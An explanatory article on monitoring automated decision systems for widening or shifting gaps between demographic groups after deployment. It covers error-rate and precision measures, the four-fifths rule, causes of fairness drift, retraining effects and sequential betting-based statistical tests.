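# Monitoring automated decisions for unequal outcomes between groups after deployment

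## What is measured after an automated system goes live

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, approves or flags people on behalf of an organisation. A bank may use one to set credit limits, a welfare office to select claims for checking, and a hospital to estimate which patients will soon return. Some systems act alone, while others give a score to a nurse, judge or caseworker, who then decides. Advisory systems also count because staff may follow most of the advice, and may follow it more readily for some people than for others.

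Before launch, an organisation can test whether an automated system treats men and women, or different ethnic groups, alike. Monitoring after deployment repeatedly makes the same comparison for the people who actually pass through the system. The basic quantity is the group gap, which is the difference or ratio between two groups on one measure, such as the share of people the system wrongly flags. Fairness drift is a change in a group gap after launch, whether the gap widens, narrows or reverses.

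A test at launch covers one population and one way of using the software, and either can change while the software stays the same. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports the performance of a live advisory model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the median month of its first year, clinicians had to screen 19 flagged patients for each one who went on to have the outcome. From February 2021 the figure was 136. The increase coincided with the hospital's decision to run the model on a much broader set of patients; within the original population the figure was 22. These figures cover all patients together, so they are not evidence of a gap between groups. But if the new patients had come mostly from one ethnic group,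 that group would have had most of the extra false alarms, and no test at launch could have shown this.

### The basic measures

The usual measures come from four counts. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people have the outcome that the system predicts, such as an overpaid claim or a return to hospital, the system might flag 160 of them and miss 40. If it also flags 80 of the other 800, it correctly leaves 720 unflagged.

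| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Do not have the outcome | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of people who have the outcome | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% |
| Selection rate: share whom the system flags | 240 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| False positive rate: share of people without the outcome whom the system flags | 80 ÷ 800 | 10% |
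| False negative rate: share of people with the outcome whom the system misses | 40 ÷ 200 | 20% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who have the outcome | 160 ÷ 240 | 67% |

Much confusion comes from the measures' different denominators. The 80 people flagged by mistake are one in ten of the people with nothing wrong and one in three of the people flagged, so an agency can cite the first figure and a critic the second, and both are correct. The Vanderbilt figure is the reciprocal of precision, or the number of people screened per case found. For the table it is 240 ÷ 160, or 1.5, while values of 19 and 136 correspond to precisions of about 5% and 0.7%.

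Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs, so measuring it requires the predicted risks, which the table lacks. If the system gave the 240 flagged people an average risk of 67% and the other 760 an average of 5%, its predictions match the observed rates (160 ÷ 240 and 40 ÷ 760). If it gave the flagged people an average of 50%, that average implies 120 cases among them, but 160 occurred, a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.33. When the ratio is 1.33 in one group and 1.0 in another, the same score corresponds to a higher actual risk in the first group. Davis and colleagues warn that an overall ratio is crude, because errors at high and low risks can cancel out.

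A monitor can compute selection rates on the day of the decision because they do not depend on later outcomes. The other measures require each person's actual outcome, which may become known late or not at all.

### Equal error rates, unequal benefits

Suppose the table describes group A, group B also has 1,000 people but a base rate of only 10%, and the system has the same error rates in both groups.

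| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |

If a flag leads to useful treatment, the system reaches 160 people in group A who need it and 80 in group B. If a flag holds up a payment, more than half of the holds in group B affect people who did nothing wrong, compared with a third in group A. No adjustment can remove all of these differences at once, because when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision.

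Counts of flags and errors miss some consequences of automated decisions. Suppose a system with a false positive rate of 10% in both groups wrongly holds payments for 80 people in group A and 90 in group B. If each hold lasts one week in group A and four weeks in group B, perhaps because the office has few caseworkers who speak group B's language, group A loses 80 person-weeks of payments and group B loses 360. Monitoring therefore also has to record money paid, treatment given and days of delay.

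For health care, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a single figure for how well off a group is once a model guides its treatment:

$$sNB = 1 - \pi + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right)$$

Here π is the group's base rate, N its size, and TP and FP the numbers of people correctly and wrongly flagged. The threshold t is the risk at which the treatment's benefits start to outweigh its drawbacks. The weight λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a full cure). A score of 1 means the outcome places no burden on the group, and 0 means everyone in it has the outcome and goes untreated.

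With t at 20%, four needless treatments offset the benefit of one useful one. With λ at 0.5, group A rises from 0.80 without the system to 0.87 with it, and group B rises from 0.90 to about 0.93. Equal error rates therefore give group A more than twice group B's gain. Although the system would fail a requirement of equal gains, it narrows the health gap between the groups from 0.10 to about 0.06, which is welcome because group A started worse off.

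Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. They built models of five-year diabetes risk from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, to decide who should enter a lifestyle programme. With nobody treated, scores per 10,000 people were 9,801 for white participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised them to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk among Asian participants and gave them 32 fewer points of benefit. Treating a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but did so by harming both groups with needless treatment. A narrower gap therefore does not prove improvement, so a monitor should track each group's score as well as the gap.

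The choice is starker when resources are scarce. In the same team's lung cancer example, where only 3% of people could have a scan, changing the cut-off for the most deprived fifth of the population relative to everyone else's changed total benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but changed benefit within the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000.

Because the formula includes the base rate, a group's score falls when the disease becomes more common, even if the model works exactly as before. It therefore makes sense to track the gain over no treatment separately from the score.

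### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

To measure a gap, the monitor compares each group's rate with that of a comparator group, usually the largest group, whose rates fluctuate least. The monitor can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other, and over time the gap can widen by one method while narrowing by the other.

| | Comparator approved | Other group approved | Difference | Ratio |
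|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
| Two years later | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 0.60 |

A gap between two groups can narrow when measured as a difference but widen when measured as a ratio. If approval rates fall from 40% and 30% to 20% and 12%, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, but the second group's chance of approval drops from three quarters of the comparator's to three fifths. The ratio also depends on whether the monitor counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 96% and 90% give a ratio of 0.94, which looks harmless, but the corresponding refusal rates of 4% and 10% give a ratio of 2.5. The difference is 6 points either way. Publishing both underlying rates, with the number of people behind each, lets readers calculate whichever measure matters to them.

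The best-known threshold for a large gap between groups is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring and promotion. Under these guidelines, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. People who monitor other kinds of decisions have adopted this threshold by convention, and treat a gap as large enough to matter if the ratio between two groups' rates is below 0.80 or above its reciprocal, 1.25.

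The original rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, however small that group is. This can mislead anyone who recomputes the ratios every quarter. If 14 of 20 applicants from a tiny group succeed, their 70% rate becomes the comparator, and a large group whose rate has stayed at 50% now has a ratio of 0.71. Under the guidelines, a difference that exceeds the rule's threshold may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and the agency may then look at evidence from a longer period. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

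Hiring software falls under the same law. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) covers adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that deals with employment. The agency planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, employers would still be liable under the statute for practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. Some states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

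### The state of the metrics in medicine

In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of literature for metrics of whether a clinical model disadvantages a person or group. The final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), reports 63 metrics from 42 studies. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one of those, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness.

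Matos and colleagues reject several popular metrics. They advise against comparing overall accuracy because it lumps misses and false alarms together. In Group B above, the system is right about 890 of the 1,000 members, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 900. They also advise against reporting "equalised odds" as a single number, because it merges two error rates and a reader cannot tell which one changed. They accept error rates reported side by side, with caution. They recommend comparing how well a model ranks people in each group, as long as calibration is checked too.

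One objection to error rates is that they depend on a cut-off, which a researcher may have chosen arbitrarily. This objection is strongest before launch. Once a system is live, the organisation has fixed a cut-off and uses it to decide who gets help or is investigated, so the error rates describe what happened to the people it was applied to.

Selection rates are worth measuring even when outcomes are recorded, because the recorded outcomes can be skewed. Matos and colleagues cite an American model, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. The model predicted costs well, and its bias was discovered only after deployment.

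They also doubt that equality should be the target, and would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group. One measure of performance is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. On this measure, a gap between 0.90 and 0.80 may mean something quite different in a clinic from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60, though both are 0.10. The grades are expert judgement, since the team didn't run simulations or compare metrics on data. Two of the weaknesses they list directly affect monitoring, namely that most of the metrics come without confidence intervals and that there is little guidance on how many people a comparison needs.

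### The monitoring cycle

In practice monitoring is a loop of seven steps.

1. Choose the measures and the groups. Where a flag is a burden, the false positive rate and the length of any delay matter most; where it brings help, the false negative rate and the treatment received. The Vanderbilt team chose the number of patients to screen per case found, because clinics weigh that workload against the benefit. Combined groups, such as older Black women, can reveal gaps that separate figures for age, race and sex conceal, though their numbers are often small.

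2. Log every decision: the date, the score, the cut-off, the version of the software and the group, or whatever will later stand in for the group. For an advisory tool the log needs both the advice and what the human then did. Otherwise nobody can tell a gap in the scores from a gap in how staff use them.

3. Attach outcomes. Months later, someone links each decision to what followed, including the money, treatment or delay that the person received.

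4. Compute the gaps by period, with a margin of error. If a group has 200 people without the outcome in a given month and the system flags 10% of them, the uncertainty runs from roughly 6% to 14%. With 2,000 people it runs from about 9% to 11%. A small organisation may have to pool several months, and will then notice a change later.

5. Set an alarm, preferably before the first results come in. The rule should state how large a gap matters and how sure the monitor must be that it is real. Checking an ordinary statistical test every month produces more and more false alarms, which is why some monitors use tests designed for continuous checking.

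6. Investigate. A broken data feed is worth ruling out first, then a change in who enters the system or in how staff respond to it. The numbers alone may not settle the matter. At Vanderbilt, a second model predicted readmissions, and in its last year of evaluation the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to drift down. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean better care or worse calibration.

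7. Act. The organisation can repair the data, recalibrate or retrain the model, move the cut-off, limit the system to the people for whom it works, or switch it off. A vendor's licence may forbid local changes, in which case pausing the tool and reporting the fault may be all that is left. Davis and colleagues listed the question of when a change in fairness justifies a pause among those for which health systems had no guidance. Any change to the system also calls for a fresh baseline, and the cycle starts again from there.

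## Why gaps between groups change when the model does not

Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes on values that its assessor updates only once every three years. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, followed those values in the county's southern suburbs after 2017. The assessor had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to price was about 27% lower. Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which lowered the ratio most there, and the gap shrank to about 23% before the assessor revalued any homes. Liu measures the gap as the slope of the ratio against price, which went from −0.46 to −0.38.

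Liu could find the cause because sale prices are public. An office that scores benefit claims or patients usually knows only that a gap between groups has changed, and has to work out why.

### Five things that can change

The people who apply can change. If women go from 10% of applicants to 30% and nothing else changes, the overall figures move, but the rates among women and the gaps between groups stay the same. This is called demographic shift. Often the mix within a group changes too, for example when a bank's advertising brings in younger women with short credit histories. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

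Base rates can change, for example when a disease spreads in one district or a factory closes in another. This is usually called label shift or prior shift.

The link between inputs and outcomes can change. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines concept drift as the same inputs corresponding to different outcomes at different times. For example, after a reform of benefit rules, a part-time job may no longer be associated with overpayment.

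The cut-off can change, sometimes without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose an office has time to check the 240 highest-scoring claims each month, and groups A and B each supply 120 of them. If scores in group A rise, the cut-off rises too, so the office checks more of A's claims and fewer of B's, even though B's scores have not changed.

Finally, the organisation can retrain the model, which changes the scores themselves.

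Each row of the table covers one change on its own, and the cut-off is fixed in every row except the one about cut-offs. "Moves" means that the measure generally changes within the affected group, though the effects can cancel out in particular cases.

| What changes | Selection rate | Error rates | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the groups | Stays | Stay | Stays | Stays |
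| Mix of people within a group | Moves | Move | Moves | Stays |
| Base rate alone | Moves | Stay | Moves | Moves |
| Link between inputs and outcome | Stays | Move | Moves | Moves |
| Cut-off | Moves | Move | Moves | Stays |
| Model, through retraining | Can move | Can move | Can move | Can move |

Under concept drift, the selection rate does not change because the inputs, and therefore the scores, are the same as before. An organisation that tracks only approvals would miss the drift.

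### When only the base rate changes

The row for base rates rests on a result that Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, published in February 2026. They assume that, within each group, people with the outcome have the same spread of inputs as before, and so do people without it. Only the proportions of the two change, and they may change by different amounts in different groups. With X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and A for the group, the assumption is

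$$P_{\text{later}}(X \mid Y, A) = P_{\text{launch}}(X \mid Y, A)$$

while the base rate, P(Y = 1 | A), is free to move. A disease that becomes more common in one group, but causes the same symptoms in those who have it, fits this description.

A group's error rates stay the same if its sick members and its healthy members each have the same spread of inputs as before. A score depends only on the inputs (and perhaps the group), so the sick members' scores also have the same spread as before. The true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, is the share of those scores above the cut-off, so it cannot change. The same argument for the healthy members shows that the false positive rate cannot change either.

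Selection rate and precision mix sick and healthy people together, so they depend on how many there are of each. With π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{selection rate} = \pi\,TPR + (1-\pi)\,FPR$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,TPR}{\pi\,TPR + (1-\pi)\,FPR}$$

Groups A and B in the earlier example of equal error rates can also represent one group at two dates. The group's true positive rate stays at 0.8 and its false positive rate at 0.1, but its base rate falls from 20% to 10%. Its selection rate then falls from 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%, and its precision falls from 67% to 47%. If the comparison group's base rate stays at 20%, the ratio of selection rates falls from 1.00 to 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold, even though the model has not changed since it passed at launch.

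The selection rate rises or falls with the base rate, by 0.7 percentage points for each point. Precision changes nonlinearly, and would drop from 47% to 30% if the base rate fell further, from 10% to 5%. The scores are also no longer calibrated, since a score that corresponded to a 67% risk at launch now corresponds to a 47% risk.

Equal selection rates are therefore easily lost when base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can have them at two dates with different base rates only if it is useless, flagging people with and without the outcome equally often, or if the changes in the two groups' base rates are in one particular ratio. When both groups have the same error rates, the second condition requires both base rates to change by the same number of percentage points.

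Asiaee and Aryan's experiments confirm the algebra but little else. In simulated data, the combined gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates rose from almost nothing to over 0.2. For a test on census records, they resampled the people to make the assumption hold, so the test doesn't show how often it holds in a live system.

### Three ways for a base rate to halve

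A base rate can also fall from 20% to 10% in ways that break the assumption. For example, a system with only two risk levels might at launch flag 240 of every 1,000 people, whose risk is 67%, and not flag the other 760, whose risk is 5%. The base rate could then halve because fewer cases occur but they resemble the earlier ones, because fewer high-risk people apply, or because a new treatment halves everyone's risk.

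| | At launch | Fewer cases, same inputs | Fewer high-risk applicants | Everyone's risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% | 67% | 33% |

So the error rates stay fixed only under the assumption. If fewer high-risk people apply, the system misses about half of the remaining cases instead of a fifth. (Precision stays at exactly 67% there because the example has only two risk levels; with a finer score it would usually move too.)

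The distinction matters when an analyst estimates a new base rate before outcomes arrive. Under the assumption, the analyst can solve the selection-rate equation for π, and an observed selection rate of 17% correctly gives (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 10%. If everyone's risk has halved, the same calculation still gives 20%, so the analyst would see no change. If fewer high-risk people apply, it gives a base rate slightly below zero, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

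*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that the direction of cause and effect determines whether a new mix of patients changes a model's error rates or its calibration. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a new mix changes how common the disease is but not which symptoms it causes. Calibration therefore changes, while error rates stay the same. In prognosis, inputs such as age and cholesterol help to cause a later heart attack. A new mix changes the inputs but not the risk for people with the same inputs, so error rates change and calibration does not. When a third factor causes both the input and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, both error rates and calibration can change.

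To test this, van Amsterdam reused a registry of cardiovascular models that included 1,170 later validations of 342 models. The prognostic models' ability to rank patients varied more from setting to setting than the diagnostic models' did. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, with 16 validations between them, so the comparison is lopsided. If the reasoning is right, assuming a fixed distribution of inputs for each outcome suits diagnosis much better than credit default or reoffending, which Asiaee and Aryan also give as examples. In those two cases, inputs such as income and earlier arrests come before the outcome.

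Even in diagnosis the assumption is only approximate, because many diseases come in degrees. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. If a disease becomes rarer because a whole population has become healthier, more of the remaining cases are mild, so the test misses a larger share of them. It also gives fewer false alarms. Both error rates shifted substantially in their simulation, but real tests seem to vary less. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which showed a significant link between prevalence and error rates. In that review, the false positive rate fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence fell. At that pace, halving a prevalence of 20% would lower a false positive rate of 10% to between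 5% and 9%.

Several changes can also happen at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. On American cases from the service that supplied its training data, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, and some skin conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed. For example, among older women with one common growth, the median case had five photographs in the Colombian data and three in the American data. None of the requirements for a gap to stay fixed were met.

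In the same work, a correction widened the gap between groups after a shift. The model predicted long stays in intensive care, and its accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates by age in general units, which cut the difference there to 0.8 points but raised it to 11.4 points in cardiac units. Both examples compare places rather than dates, so they give little evidence of how fast a gap drifts at a single site.

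### Why one alarm can contradict another

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, replied that a high-risk score had the same precision for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how with one equation, in which PPV stands for precision and FNR for the false negative rate:

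$$FPR = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Among N people, πN have the outcome, and the system correctly flags πN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − π)N people without the outcome.

If two groups have equal precision and equal false negative rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a precision of 67% and a false negative rate of 20%, a base rate of 20% gives a false positive rate of 10%, and a base rate of 10% gives 4.4%. Among the 6,150 defendants in the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black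 defendants as for white defendants.

A similar conflict affects raw scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration in each group, and for average scores that are the same in both groups among people with the outcome (call this average y) and among people without it (x). In a calibrated group, the average score over everybody equals the base rate, so

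$$\pi y + (1-\pi)x = \pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction on the right is undefined. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

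Suppose two groups start with base rates of 20% and identical performance measures, and one group's base rate then falls to 10% while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. An alarm on precision will go off and an alarm on error rates will not, even though both are working properly. If the organisation then raises that group's cut-off until its precision is back at 67%, the two groups' error rates will differ. For example, if the stricter cut-off raises the group's false negative rate to 40%, its false positive rate will be 3.3%, compared with 20% and 10% in the other group, and the alarm on error rates will go off. The correction that Asiaee and Aryan propose has a similar side effect. In their simulated data, separate cut-offs reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the combined gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

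These theorems do not explain every gap. If two groups have base rates of 20% and 19%, and the first has a false positive rate of 10%, then equal precision and equal false negative rates require a false positive rate of 9.4% in the second. A monitor who finds 5% instead has to look for another cause.

### Retraining on pooled data

Retraining a model on recent records may not correct drift, because conditions can change after those records are made. In 2021 Cook County's assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago, and Liu estimates that it removed about half of the overvaluation of cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The same system was extended to the southern suburbs in 2023 but had no detectable effect on the overvaluation there, partly because the market had already corrected some of it. The model was also trained on data from a boom in the cheaper neighbourhoods that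 stalled that year, so its new values were too high where prices had risen fastest.

A different problem arises when one model has to serve groups of unequal size. Training usually minimises the average error over all records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write that average as a sum in which each group's error counts in proportion to its size:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g (\text{share of group } g)\times(\text{error in group } g)$$

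If group B makes up 5% of the records, a one-point improvement for the other 95% outweighs any deterioration of less than 19 points in group B.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has the value 1, and the model must predict a single number for all of them. If the groups are the same size and error is measured as squared distance, the prediction with the lowest average error is 0, and both groups have an error of 1. If the −1 group makes up 95% of the data, the best prediction is −0.9, which gives that group an error of 0.01 and the other an error of 3.61. If error is measured as absolute distance, the best prediction is the majority's own value, even when the majority is only 51%. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the imbalance can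 grow if people the model serves badly leave, because they are then missing from the next round of training data.

Real models have more freedom than this. If the inputs distinguish the groups, a flexible model can fit both, and records from a large group can help it learn patterns that the small group shares. The conflict arises when one rule has to cover people for whom different rules would be best. It can still be severe. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) reports that a model trained in the ordinary way on celebrity photographs was right 99% of the time in its best group and 37% in its worst.

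More records from the small group help most. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, the make-up of the training data affected each group's accuracy more consistently than giving extra weight to existing records. Under their model of how error falls with sample size, even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should over-represent small groups, because an extra record reduces error more in a group with few records. If a group's error falls in inverse proportion to its number of records, a group with 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data.

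The same weighted sum explains how an overall score can hold steady while a small group's score falls. Suppose one group makes up 95% of cases and the other 5%, and both start with an error rate of 10%. If retraining lowers the larger group's rate to 9% and raises the smaller group's to 25%, the overall rate falls from 10% to 9.8%. A dashboard that tracks only the overall rate would show a slight improvement.

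Retraining can change outcomes for groups even when the data stay the same, because training involves random choices. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) reports that repeated training runs produced models with the same overall accuracy but different numbers of patients from each subgroup among the top-ranked. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied surgical records of US veterans and found that updates aimed at the whole population sometimes widened gaps between groups, sometimes narrowed them and sometimes left them unchanged.

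An update that adds information available for only some people can also improve a model's results overall but worsen them for people without that information. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated this with 78,475 emergency department visits. Their model ranks patients three hours after arrival by how likely they are to need admission, and the update added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have. When each version marked the top 20% of patients for attention, the updated one marked more of the admitted patients overall. However, it marked only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old inputs. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

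The list had a fixed length, so patients with test results, who now had higher scores, displaced patients without them. The loss appeared in every race, age, sex and insurance group that Siddappa and colleagues checked, although measured calibration had improved. The share of patients with results also differed by race, so an update like this can widen a racial gap even when race is not an input. Separate cut-offs for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost detections, with almost no loss among the other patients.

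## Statistical tests that watch a stream of decisions

A monitor that compares two groups every month will sometimes find a gap when nothing has changed, because each month brings different people. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level accepts one false alarm in twenty. Twelve independent monthly tests each stay silent with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

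$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Testing more groups and measures produces many more false alarms. An agency that compares four smaller groups with the largest one on three measures runs 12 tests a month, or 144 a year, and should expect about seven false alarms a year. Testing all the data since launch, instead of each month separately, only slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm. That chance is about 19% after ten tests and approaches 100% as testing continues.

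The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve checks, each would have to reach significance at 0.42%. A monitor with no end date has no fixed number of tests to divide by, but it can set the threshold at 2.5% for the first check and halve it for each later one, so that the thresholds never add up to more than 5%. By the twelfth check the threshold is about 1 in 80,000, so only a very large gap would set off the alarm.

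The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits an office that can investigate several at once. With twelve p-values and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest with 5%/12, the second smallest with twice that, and so on, and raises an alarm for every result up to the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. It accounts for testing many groups on one date but not for repeating the tests on many dates.

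### A test built on bets

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test, which anyone may check after every case without raising the false alarm rate. Imagine a sceptic who believes that a system wrongly flags group A more often than group B. She starts with 1 unit of money. People without the outcome arrive in pairs, one from each group, and before seeing each pair she chooses a stake λ. Her wealth K then changes according to

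$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_A - \hat{Y}_B)\bigr)$$

where Ŷ is 1 if the system flagged the person and 0 if it did not. With a fixed stake of 0.2, the first few pairs might go like this:

| Pair | A flagged? | B flagged? | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | No | No | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1.2 | 1.15 |
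| 5 | Yes | No | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the two false positive rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so no choice of stake gives the bettor an expected profit. If group A's rate is higher, her wealth tends to grow. The alarm goes off when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 when α is 5%.

The guarantee rests on Ville's inequality. Suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as she has 20. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so her expected wealth when she stops is at most the 1 she started with. If she reaches 20 with probability p, her expected wealth is also at least 20p, because she can never go into debt. Therefore 20p ≤ 1, and p is at most 5%. This bound holds for the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it.

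If the false positive rates are 20% and 10%, a stake of 0.2 raises the sceptic's wealth to 20 after about 200 pairs. A stake of 0.8 would lose her nearly everything on the same data, because one loss cancels several gains. Chugg and colleagues therefore start the stake at zero, adjust it after each result and cap it at 0.5 in either direction (a negative stake is a bet that B has the higher rate). The expected time to detection grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap makes detection take at least four times as long.

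When one group is scarce, the sceptic waits for its next member and bets against the average of everyone who has arrived from the other group meanwhile, so the speed of the test depends on how often members of the small group arrive. With five groups, she plays four games at once and must reach 80 in any one of them. To allow for a tolerated gap, she splits her money between two games, one for each direction, subtracts the tolerated gap from each result, and must reach 40 in either game. This version suits most organisations better, since few systems have a gap of exactly zero at launch and a test of exact equality will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial difference. However, gaps just above the tolerance take very long to confirm. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 takes on the order of a hundred times as long as a gap of 15.

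Chugg and colleagues ran their experiments on credit default, census and health insurance records, with models that treated groups unequally by about 3 points in the credit data and 6 in the insurance data. They compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the one observed. When they repeated the permutation test after every batch without correction, it occasionally detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With the halving correction, it was usually slower. In another run on the census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its promised false alarm rate in this run, while the betting test stayed within its own. They didn't test other sequential methods, so the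 results show an advantage only over repeated fixed-sample tests.

### Changes that come after a long fair period

The sceptic's money shrinks while the system is fair. If both false positive rates are 10% and her stake is 0.2, she loses about 0.4% of her wealth per pair, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 0.96. After 1,000 fair pairs she has about 0.025 left. If A's rate then jumps to 20%, she needs about 450 pairs to reach 20, rather than the 200 she would need from a fresh start. After 5,000 fair pairs she needs about 1,400. An adaptive stake loses less because it stays near zero while the groups are alike, but the long record of equality then slows its adjustment to the new gap. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test detects a lasting change, with an expected detection time of the same order as the fair period plus the wait from a fresh start. This bound allows the delay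 after the change to grow with the fair period.

Fairness drift is exactly this case: a system passes at launch and goes wrong two years later. The remedy is to forget good times. In betting terms, the sceptic tops her wealth back up to 1 whenever it falls below:

$$W_t = \max(W_{t-1},\,1)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(\hat{Y}_A - \hat{Y}_B)\bigr)$$

Because the bettor can always top up her money, she is never far behind when the change comes. But she will also reach any sum eventually, even without a change, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer capped at 5%. Change detectors instead guarantee a minimum for the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length.

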